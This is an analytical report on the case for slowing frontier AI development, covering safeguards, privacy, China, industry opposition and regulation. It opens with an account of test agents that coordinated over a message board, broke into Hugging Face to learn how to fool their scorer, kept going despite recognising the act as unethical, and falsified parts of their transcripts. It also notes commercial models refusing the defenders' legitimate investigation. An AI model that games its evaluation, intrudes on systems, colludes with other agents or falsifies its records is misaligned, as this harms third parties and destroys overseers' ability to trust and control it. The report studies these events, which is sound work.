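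The agents could have done more damage, but most of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions against Hugging Face failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Adrien Carreira, an engineer at Hugging Face, noticed that the agents had run every destructive command to the cloud systems only as a simulation. This gives some reassurance about the agents' aims, but the controls still did not stop them.

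### How Hugging Face defended itself

Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely by using a language model to sort through its security alerts, whose pattern revealed the break-in. Staff then had AI agents read the full record of the attacker's actions and reconstruct what had happened. This took hours instead of the days they would have expected.

Hugging Face had trouble finding a model that would help with the investigation. The work required submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Forlini, Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

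Hugging Face said that this is no argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advised having a suitable model ready before an attack. The episode complicates the case for delay, because keeping GLM-5.2 off the market to deny it to criminals would also have denied it to these investigators. But they needed it because of an attack by a stronger model that was still in testing, so whether to hold back the strongest models is a separate decision from whether to hold back the tools defenders use.

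### What the investigators concluded

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on its premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

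They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it in less than a week. About 700 of them later joined the attack. Agents usually began looking for a way to cheat after getting an unsolvable task. OpenAI's own figures fit this. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

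Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts, including OpenAI's, had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. But within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any exercise without solving it. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got each answer. OpenAI later established that its scorer made no such check, and that the whole effort did not improve the score.

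Agents looking for anything that might help them deceive a scorer have many more possible targets than agents that only want answers, so a developer could not protect others just by keeping the answers out of reach. The agents also had information about what was allowed. Wijk and colleagues found agents recognising in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the task, yet more than 90% of the agents active on the board at its height quickly joined in.

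These findings have limits. The investigation left out the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI and the company's response. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from what they published; they say they noted every important removal. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They needed AI to read so much material, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the AI agents they used included one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra doubted that it had deceived them but said they could not confirm this.

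Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed login details, Martin reports. In May, METR had published an assessment of agents used inside these four companies. It listed 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The list can't be used to calculate a rate because it doesn't include the number of tasks the agents completed without incident.

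### Would a slower pace have prevented it?

Halting the hacking tests might have protected Hugging Face, but delaying the release of new models would not have, since the model mainly responsible was never going to be released. About six weeks passed between the first warning signs in late May and the attack, and the people who handled the outage in July did not know what their colleagues had seen. If OpenAI had halted the tests until someone had explained those signs, the agents would have had no opportunity to attack in July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

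One can read the same six weeks as evidence against relying on time. OpenAI had the warning and the time to act on it, but lacked the monitoring and communication to understand it. More weeks without these might have changed little. Developers also use hacking tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, so a long halt on the tests would leave everyone knowing less about the next model.

Cotra puts more weight on the pace of progress. She told Axios that securing test environments, on its own, is a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes in whatever developers build. Slower progress would give people more time to build defences before the next generation of agents arrives, but it would not remove the agents' motive to cheat, which seems to come partly from training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment's limits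 became more common during one of the prototype's training runs, and that training had rewarded them. Cotra wants developers, researchers and governments to work out how to train models without that motive, and to agree on minimum standards that apply to everyone.

OpenAI slowed down afterwards. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company cut off its own researchers' access to the prototype, tightened controls "at the cost of research velocity", and paused some of its training for two weeks. In August it accepted that it might have to pace the growth of its models' abilities so that its safeguards stay ahead. However, it expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to become capable of similar attacks soon. A pause at one company can keep that company's agents under control while it repairs its safeguards, but Hugging Face would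 still have to prepare for attacks by other developers' agents.

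## What is the case for slowing down?

Supporters of a slowdown argue that safeguards take time to build, that some harms are permanent, that a company that is cautious alone falls behind its competitors, and that governments may later be unable to intervene. These arguments are strongest for security and for loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. They are weaker for privacy, because companies can misuse personal data at any pace of development.

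Only the argument about safeguards directly supports slowing AI progress. The others support stopping particular acts, imposing rules on all companies at once, or preparing now to intervene later.

### Safeguards take time

1. Developers and defenders need time to build safeguards for each new level of AI ability.
2. Abilities are growing faster than people can build the safeguards.
3. Slowing the growth in abilities would slow work on safeguards by less.

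Therefore, a slower pace would help safeguards catch up.

Suppose developers need six months to secure each generation of models, and a new generation arrives every four months. After a year they have three generations to secure, which takes 18 months, so they are six months behind. A single six-month pause would clear the backlog, but it would build up again once the four-month pace resumed. Slowing the pace to one generation every six months would stop the backlog from growing but would not clear it.

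Amodei defends the second premise by pointing to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He thinks this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. In June, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This makes his account plausible, although the share of code written by AI doesn't measure the speed of progress.

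The third premise is harder to defend, because AI speeds up work on safeguards too. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against badly built AI. If better models cut the work in the example from six months to three, developers could keep up without slowing down. The premise holds better for safeguards that depend on institutions, because a better model does little to make a parliament act faster. ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman wants time for society to "harden".

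### What would people do with the extra time?

Amodei thinks there was no good answer in 2023 to how a pause would be used, but he would now use the time for alignment research. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The delay would also give the public time to debate how to use the technology. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* mentions improving security around biology laboratories as another use.

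Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation. According to Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, he wants developers to make models more reliable, close the loopholes that let users get around a model's rules, and help repair critical infrastructure. Outsiders could check much of this by counting the repairs. Progress in alignment is harder to judge, because nobody can yet say how much would be enough.

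Companies could start on Hendrycks's list today without a pause. A pause would free staff and computing power for that work, but only if companies chose to use them that way or the law required it. OpenAI made poor use of its six weeks of warning before the Hugging Face break-in.

### Some harms are permanent

1. Nobody can undo certain harms, such as a leak of medical records or the release of a dangerous model's weights.
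2. A company that waits can still go ahead later.
3. Nobody can be sure beforehand which step will cause such a harm.

Therefore, companies should wait until they know more.

Some leaks cannot be undone. A patient can change a stolen password but not a leaked diagnosis. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) extends this point to models that a developer trains but never releases. Training creates many copies of a model across many chips, and the weights of the top open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to another government. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it. Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, since controlling them afterwards would be much harder.

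The second premise leaves out people who cannot wait for new treatments. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as Amodei hopes, a year's delay will also cause permanent harm, because people will die. The argument then depends on how likely and how large each harm is, not just on whether it is permanent.

Even where the argument succeeds, it favours halting particular acts over slowing everything. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, even if a slowdown delays the release from March to September. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to test the model or prepare for its release. Halting that release until the model passes a test would address the danger directly. Yet Amodei, who worries about misuse of open-weight models, does not want to ban them. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement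 that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

### Caution is expensive for one company

1. A developer that slows down alone loses customers, staff and investors to its rivals.
2. The rivals build the dangerous models anyway.

Therefore, developers will slow down enough only if they do it together.

Axios compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Whatever its rival does, a company gains a point by racing (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). So both race and score 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing down together.

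However, nobody forces these companies to race, and Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) makes this objection in its title. Amodei's account gives the objection some support. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that rivals copy its safety practices once job candidates tell them those practices decided where they would work. If a good reputation raised the score for slowing down alone from 1 to 3, a company would do better to slow down even against a racing rival. But the rival would still gain by racing, so reputation alone would not slow them both.

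The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees a further problem with leading by example. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic's effort to stay at the front also pushes others to go faster, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate".

Competition may keep companies from slowing down even when they want to, which is why they turn to governments. That pressure is not evidence that a slowdown is worthwhile. Asking for a law also invites suspicion, because a law that slows frontier AI development protects the companies already at the frontier. Altman says any arrangement must avoid the appearance of collusion or of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage.

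The same logic applies to personal data. A company that keeps its AI agent out of people's inboxes may lose customers to one that doesn't. A data rule that applied to both companies would remove this disadvantage without slowing their research.

### Governments may lose the ability to intervene

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. His argument, published in August 2026, runs roughly as follows:

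1. Governments may one day conclude that they must restrain AI development.
2. Some developments would make restraint impossible or far more costly, and many of them are hard to reverse.
3. Nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late.
4. Keeping the option open costs relatively little today.

Therefore, governments should act now to keep it open.

He would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. Governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict some research, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models, which he does not consider catastrophically dangerous.

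Barnett lists 15 developments that would undermine such a ban. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The reversible ones are mostly political, such as the influence of AI companies or a state's refusal to allow inspections. Progress in training methods is one of the five he rates as almost impossible to reverse. By the estimates he cites, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If the trend continued for about ten and a half years at the slow end of that range, or less than three at the fast end, a single chip could train a model as able as one that needs 100,000 chips today, and a government could not find every such chip.

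That spread supports the claim that nobody knows how long the chance to act will last. But anyone could use the same uncertainty to demand early action in any year, whatever the evidence, so the argument depends heavily on the measures imposing only a small burden. Barnett's measures include tracking chips, requiring companies to report their models' abilities, and talks with China. These look like a small burden compared with a halt. He also suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers, which would leave them dependent on large cloud companies.

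Barnett says his measures do not amount to a halt. He also notes that governments would need much the same equipment to steer, slow or stop AI, so someone who opposes a slowdown could still accept much of his advice.

### Four proposals, from mild to severe

| Proposal (2026) | What would slow or stop | Who would act | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Nothing yet; governments would develop the means | US government and other countries | Open |
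| Amodei's three-step plan, September | Growth in frontier models' abilities | Companies, democratic governments, then all major powers | As long as safeguards need |
| Amodei's five principles, November | Use of a much stronger model to build the next one | US lawmakers | Perhaps 60 to 90 days each time |
| Hendrycks's pause, November | The largest training runs | Government | Indefinite |

The signatories of the July letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for pacing AI research that AI itself carries out. The tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but news reports presented the letter as a call to slow AI down. By early August, 1,324 employees had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.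 Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes one signatory, Dean Ball, who has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

Amodei's September plan goes further. Each frontier company would give embedded, independent evaluators access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that it could be verified. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet. A global agreement would probably take longer than that to negotiate, so on his timetable companies and democratic governments would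 have to act first.

In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for US law. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. A "speed limit" would make them wait before using a much stronger model to develop its successor. The last principle is to pace the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training. States could pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed the rules. Parks (2026), in *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay*, expects the issue to come up in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

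In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself absurdly short. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car and not just slow down. He assumes that once self-improvement takes off, AI might be six generations from the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law, would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter, because companies could continue their research with older models during each wait.

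Hendrycks would stop the largest training runs. He used to prefer narrow technical rules, but says companies blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" is now necessary. This is a political reason for a pause, and it doesn't show whether the narrow rules would have worked. He would exempt specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and companies could still sell access to existing models.

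The exemption partly addresses the worry about lost cures. Constantin reports that Hendrycks thinks the leading companies, apart from Google, have few people working on healthcare because they earn their money from coding. General-purpose models may still help medical researchers elsewhere, so a pause could slow their work. The pause would also need an agreed condition for ending. At the event where Hendrycks spoke, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that enforcing such a ban would require a surveillance state.

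### How far the arguments cover privacy

Privacy hardly appears in these proposals. Amodei names loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as the main risks, and the July signatories worried about systems that people can't understand or control. Some of the planned security work would also protect privacy, since a hospital that fixes its software also protects its patients' records, but it would not affect companies that deliberately misuse data.

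The argument from permanent harm applies best to privacy, but it supports halting a particular use of data, such as an agent's access to a whole mailbox, rather than slowing AI in general. Barnett's worry about losing control of chips applies poorly to privacy, because a privacy regulator needs a company it can investigate and fine, and the number of chips in the world makes little difference to that. The regulator does lose control once personal data has spread, or once anyone can download a model that has memorised the data.

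A pause on training could make privacy worse for a while. Under Hendrycks's plan, some companies might move staff from research to products and connect their agents to more inboxes sooner.

Developers could also spend the extra time on privacy safeguards, such as leak tests and limits on agents, but somebody would have to require this work. Lawmakers could do so by including privacy in the risk assessments that Amodei proposes.

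### What Americans say about speed and safety

Supporters of caution could first cite a 2025 Gallup survey that asked people to choose between rules for AI and faster development. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if it meant reducing those rules, and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% favored keeping the rules, as did 79% of both Republicans and independents.

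Given the question's wording, the responses show that most people would accept slower progress to keep rules, but not that they want slower progress for its own sake. Someone who favours strict rules and rapid development would have to choose the same answer as someone who wants a halt. The question also combined AI safety with data security, so it is unclear how many people were thinking of their personal data. It did not specify the length of the delay, and the survey did not ask which rules people wanted to keep. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

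Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) surveyed 3,152 adults in June 2026. Their summary, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), covers AI use, trust, training and the economy, but gives no new figure on whether people prefer rules or speed.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later survey that Quinnipiac University Poll released in September, found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Asked what the companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. These answers are better evidence of support for a slower pace, because people chose it directly. The poll also found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves, although Amodei's plan mainly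 addresses the agents.

The AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI without presenting safety as a benefit of slowing down. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say it was too fast (76% to 54%). The 64% total may be lower than in other polls because the question was different. People can dislike the speed of AI for reasons such as lost jobs, or accept it and still want strict rules.

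## What is the case for steering without slowing down?

Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would delay AI's benefits, let less careful rivals take the lead, and deprive defenders of the capable AI they need to find and fix security flaws. They also argue that rules on use would prevent most privacy harm more directly than a slowdown would, and that the leading companies could design a slowdown to protect their own position. The privacy argument is the strongest. The argument about rivals is strong against a long pause in one country but weak against a short one.

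The opponents disagree about what should happen instead. Some want binding rules, while others want little regulation of any kind and expect companies to steer themselves.

### Industry opposition in September 2026

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, answered Amodei's call for a slowdown three days after it appeared. He argued that developers already have "a strong natural incentive" to align their models because nobody wants an agent that ignores their wishes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). He also pointed to the "significant liability" that companies face for harm (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He wrote that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months over safety and security without asking anyone else to do the same. Later that month, he rejected "some kind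 of industrywide coordination" in an interview (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026).

Zuckerberg's incentive works when the customer is the one harmed. If an agent orders the wrong shoes, its user notices and may switch to another agent. But an agent that reads a medical result in its user's mailbox may harm the person who sent it, who isn't a customer and may never find out. The incentive is also absent when a system has no customers, as with the prototype mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

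Liability fills some of this gap, but slowly. In August, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of US states that it had misled consumers about the harm its social media platforms could do to children and teenagers. The prospect of such a settlement may make a company more careful, but this one came long after the platforms had become part of teenagers' lives, and customers had not forced the change by leaving.

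Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, went further than Zuckerberg. He said that companies should pause if they find that their products are unsafe, but should otherwise "run as fast as they can". He saw no need for new laws.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the *All-In* podcast that an agent that breaks into other systems is like a database fault that destroys records, and that the only choice is to stop the system and repair it. He also wanted companies to monitor their agents continuously, keep records that auditors can check, and bring in independent testers. *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026) gives an account of the interview in Chinese.

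All three men therefore accept that a company should halt its own work when it finds a serious fault. They differ from Amodei over whether anyone else should coordinate or require a slower pace. Their approach depends on the company recognising the fault, and OpenAI failed to do so before the Hugging Face attack.

### Delay withholds benefits

People die when a delay holds up new treatments. Supporters of a slowdown tend to count the harms it would prevent, but these deaths are harder to see because nobody knows which patients the treatments would have saved.

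Amodei accepts that delay has drawbacks. His best reply, given at a conference on 15 September, was that companies were using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the technology's possible value, so they could still gain more from it even if AI progress froze. That figure is a rough guess by someone who sells the technology, but it illustrates the difference between improving a model and getting people to use it.

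Suppose an existing AI tool would prevent 1,000 deaths a year if every hospital used it, but only one hospital in ten does, so it prevents 100. A better model would prevent 1,500 at full use, or 150 at the current level of adoption. Delaying that model by a year would result in 50 more deaths. If twice as many hospitals used the existing tool during that year, it would prevent another 100.

A delay would still do harm in this example, because with the better model and twice as many hospitals, the tool would prevent 300 deaths instead of 200. A delay does more harm where no existing model can do the job, as with a disease that nobody yet knows how to treat. The argument from benefits is therefore strongest for research that needs more capable models, and weaker for products that people could already be using.

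Nadella's position fits this distinction better than the headlines about a slowdown suggest. In *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, White quotes him as saying that companies need to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI" across countries, communities and companies. Much of this wider use could continue while frontier training slowed. Wider use would also bring AI into contact with more personal data, so it needs privacy safeguards whether or not the models improve.

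### Rivals would continue

President Donald Trump put this argument bluntly when he said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". If American developers stopped for a year and Chinese developers did not, the most capable models might come from companies that are not subject to American law. Those companies might also take fewer precautions.

Supporters of a slowdown see the same competition as a reason for companies and countries to slow down together. The two sides disagree partly about whether that is possible. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that restrictions by individual companies or countries would struggle to last unless both superpowers and the main laboratories took part. He compared the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which the danger eventually led rivals to discuss limits.

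How much a pause helps rivals depends on its length. Suppose a rival is four months behind and both sides normally progress at the same rate. If the leader stops for two months, it still leads by two, but if it stops for a year, it ends up eight months behind. The best Chinese open-weight models trail the best American models by some months, so the argument that pausing helps rivals is a serious objection to an indefinite American pause but a weak one to Anthropic's six-week delay. A rival could catch up faster if it copied the leader's published methods or trained on its models' outputs.

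Altman answers that a lead in building an AI system is worth little if nobody can control the system. He accepts that safety measures will slow progress, but Huamani quotes him as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

### China's two responses

The argument about rivals depends heavily on what China wants, and its government gave two rather different signals in September.

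On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes his call for "open and inclusive development of AI". White reports that Guo also said China had no plans to slow down. News coverage generally treated his remarks as a rejection of Amodei's plan, though in the remarks these outlets quote, he talks about confrontation and doesn't mention pace.

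Guo was answering a question about an essay in which Amodei proposed much more than a slowdown. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China's reaction is therefore poor evidence of how it would respond to a proposal that limited both countries equally. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States restricted China's computing power at the same time.

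The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was much more worried about the technology itself. His article appeared in the magazine of China's internet regulator on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, so he had probably written it earlier. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) sets out the six risks he described:

- Hostile groups can use fake videos and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply.
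- AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of this change.
- Foreign spies can gather state secrets and citizens' private information more easily, and Chinese users send sensitive data abroad through foreign AI products.
- Some countries use technology controls and closed products to monopolise AI.
- Companies may misuse personal information, automated decisions make it hard to assign responsibility, and the law often lags behind.
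- AI is changing how armies find targets and fight.

He also warned that outsiders could take control of popular open-source agents and that these agents could leak their users' data. Much of this overlaps with the privacy and security problems that worry people in Europe and the United States.

Chen wanted China to quickly set up a system to prevent and control AI risks while still promoting development, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The translator David Cowhig also says that China plans to advance on all AI fronts despite these concerns (Cowhig, 2026, *2026*). This policy would steer AI without slowing it down, and the state would almost certainly do the steering. Chen's first concern was the security of China's political system and ideology. A state that controls AI for that purpose might protect a citizen's medical records from foreign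 spies and still read that person's political messages.

### Channelling development instead of restricting it

The academic paper *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) gives the fullest answer to the claim that rivals leave no choice but to race. In it, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. The United States might lose. The race might cause a war, for instance if one country feared that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Or people might lose control of the AI altogether, in which case it would not matter which country had built it.

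They also doubt that China is racing. It has not shown the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons programmes, and its public statements do not suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. But China might start racing if it became convinced the United States already was, so on this view the argument about rivals could help create the competition it describes.

Some people want to build a lead in AI first and focus on safety later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI strategy, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would allow extra time for safety when it mattered most. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack before falling too far behind, and that the US government would choose to use its lead for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety.

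The case for channelling is only a short passage near the end of the paper. An international limit on AI's abilities would require monitoring that states might refuse, and better algorithms would probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run. Rendall and colleagues therefore suggest that "it may be more feasible to channel its development". Developers could favour kinds of AI that help defenders more than attackers. Countries could also share their safety research, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of a dangerous machine. The United States did something similar when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

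They are cautious about this proposal, saying that more research is needed on whether anyone can shift the balance towards defenders. They also discuss restrictions and joint international projects, and they don't recommend speed, because a race would leave less time for safety work and make cooperation harder. They support steering because restrictions may not last, which is a different argument from Huang's.

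Barnett, whose proposals appeared in the case for a slowdown, makes nearly the same forecast about algorithms, but he wants governments to prepare restrictions now because he expects them to become harder to enforce. The disagreement is over whether a restriction that eventually fails could last long enough to be useful. A ten-year limit would be worth having if researchers could solve the main safety problems in five years, but it would help much less if they needed thirty.

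### Defenders need capable AI

A slowdown could weaken defenders if it bound only careful companies. Suppose defenders use the best commercial models, while attackers use open-weight models that are six months behind. If the commercial developers stop for six months and the open-weight developers do not, the attackers catch up, and both sides then search the same software for flaws with equally good tools.

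This is a good argument against a partial slowdown. It doesn't apply in the same way to a slowdown that also covers open-weight developers, because the gap would then remain. Supporters of the argument can still point out that better models would find flaws that today's models miss, and that Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct an attack in hours.

The strongest reply is that finding flaws is no longer the slowest part of the work. Maintainers are already overwhelmed with reports. A new model that finds twice as many flaws would lengthen the queue unless it also helped people write, test and install the repairs. Attackers need only one unfixed flaw, so they could benefit sooner than defenders. A developer could avoid some of this by giving trusted defenders a new model first, which would delay its general release without slowing progress.

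Governments also disagree about who the defenders are. Chen presented two American models as signs of a growing threat to China's critical systems, although their developers may describe similar abilities as useful for defence. A government that sees foreign models as a threat has a reason to want equally capable models of its own. If the United States reserved its strongest models for American defenders, China might see that as another reason to hurry.

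### Rules on use reach privacy harm more directly

Most of the privacy harm at issue comes from what people do with data and models, such as keeping chat logs or giving an agent access to a whole mailbox. Slowing training would leave these practices in place, while a rule on use would apply to both old and new models.

Nadella makes a commercial version of this argument. He thinks the data a business produces while using a model should belong to that business. He asked listeners to imagine a database seller who claimed to own everything its customers stored. He also wants customers to be able to switch models, so that no supplier can use their knowledge as leverage against them.

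Large customers can negotiate such terms for themselves. Only a law is likely to protect individual chatbot users, who usually cannot negotiate, and people whose messages are in someone else's inbox, who have no contract with the provider.

Zuckerberg's priorities for developers show why such a law matters. He wants AI systems to understand their users' wishes and to handle that information with discretion, The Express Tribune reports. A system has to learn a good deal about people to understand what they want, so the better it understands them, the more harm it can do by mishandling the information. The company itself also has to be discreet, since it may want to use what its agent has learned to sell advertisements.

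Supporters of a slowdown can reply that rules come too late. If lawmakers need three years to pass a rule and companies introduce a new kind of AI product every year, three newer kinds will be in use by the time the rule takes effect. Chen made a similar complaint about China, where he thinks AI has outgrown existing laws and ethical principles.

Lawmakers can reduce this delay by writing rules about how organizations handle people's data instead of about particular products. The European Union's general privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared, yet Italy's regulator could use it against the chatbot within months of its launch. But broad rules leave companies less certain about what they may do, and regulators still have to interpret them for each new product.

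Steering is harder to defend where no regulator can find the person responsible for misuse, such as a stalker who has downloaded an open-weight model. In such cases, the model has to be tested before it is released, and the release halted if it fails. Testing models and halting the ones that fail does not require every developer to work more slowly.

### Who gains from a slowdown?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Safety rules can favour big companies even if they apply to everyone. Suppose audits and outside evaluators cost a developer $40 million a year. A company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $80 million would spend half. A coordinated slowdown could also keep the current leaders ahead, because other companies can catch up only by improving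 faster than they do.

Nadella worries more generally about concentration. He supports independent evaluators, but says that AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". He had already warned in June against letting a few companies take the profits from AI (Hess, 2026, *Microsoft's Satya Nadella warns against AI profits being absorbed*). He sees open-weight models as a useful check on companies that sell closed ones, because open-weight models hold down prices and leave room for businesses that build applications.

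Lawmakers could answer part of this objection by applying the expensive duties only to the largest developers, and Amodei's outline targets frontier companies. They could also let competitors, customers and independent experts help write the rules. Rejecting a slowdown would not necessarily spread power more widely. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a race without limits could leave the same few in charge.

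The critics have interests too. *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (Barmann, 2026) suggests that Zuckerberg doesn't want Meta held up while it catches up with its competitors. Nvidia sells the chips developers buy to go faster. Microsoft trains its own models and earns money running other companies' models for customers. These interests don't prove the critics' arguments wrong, just as Anthropic's interest doesn't prove Amodei's wrong. It is more useful to ask what a particular rule would cost a new competitor and which harm it would prevent.

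### Should companies set the pace at all?

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing manifestos by technology executives, also thinks Amodei's plan favours Anthropic, but he wants more government enforcement as a result. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition can drive companies to neglect safety. He calls the three parts of Amodei's September plan "potentially good ideas" and believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Karpf expects it to revise its commitments if they get in the way.

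Karpf's best example is the proposal for embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He then asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the company's employees earn, many will eventually apply for a job there. If the company's backers match those salaries, the evaluators will depend on the people they are supposed to check. He compares this to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

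Karpf wants the government to enforce rules and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could already be much more aggressive. Amodei's November outline, which came two months after Karpf's essay, would legally require outside tests and evaluators, which partly addresses Karpf's objection. Lawmakers would still have to decide who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss them.

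Karpf and Sacks both accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that suit it, but they are not allies. They differ more clearly on what would happen to a company that ignored a known danger.

| Who | What should keep companies careful | What a careless company would face |
|---|---|---|
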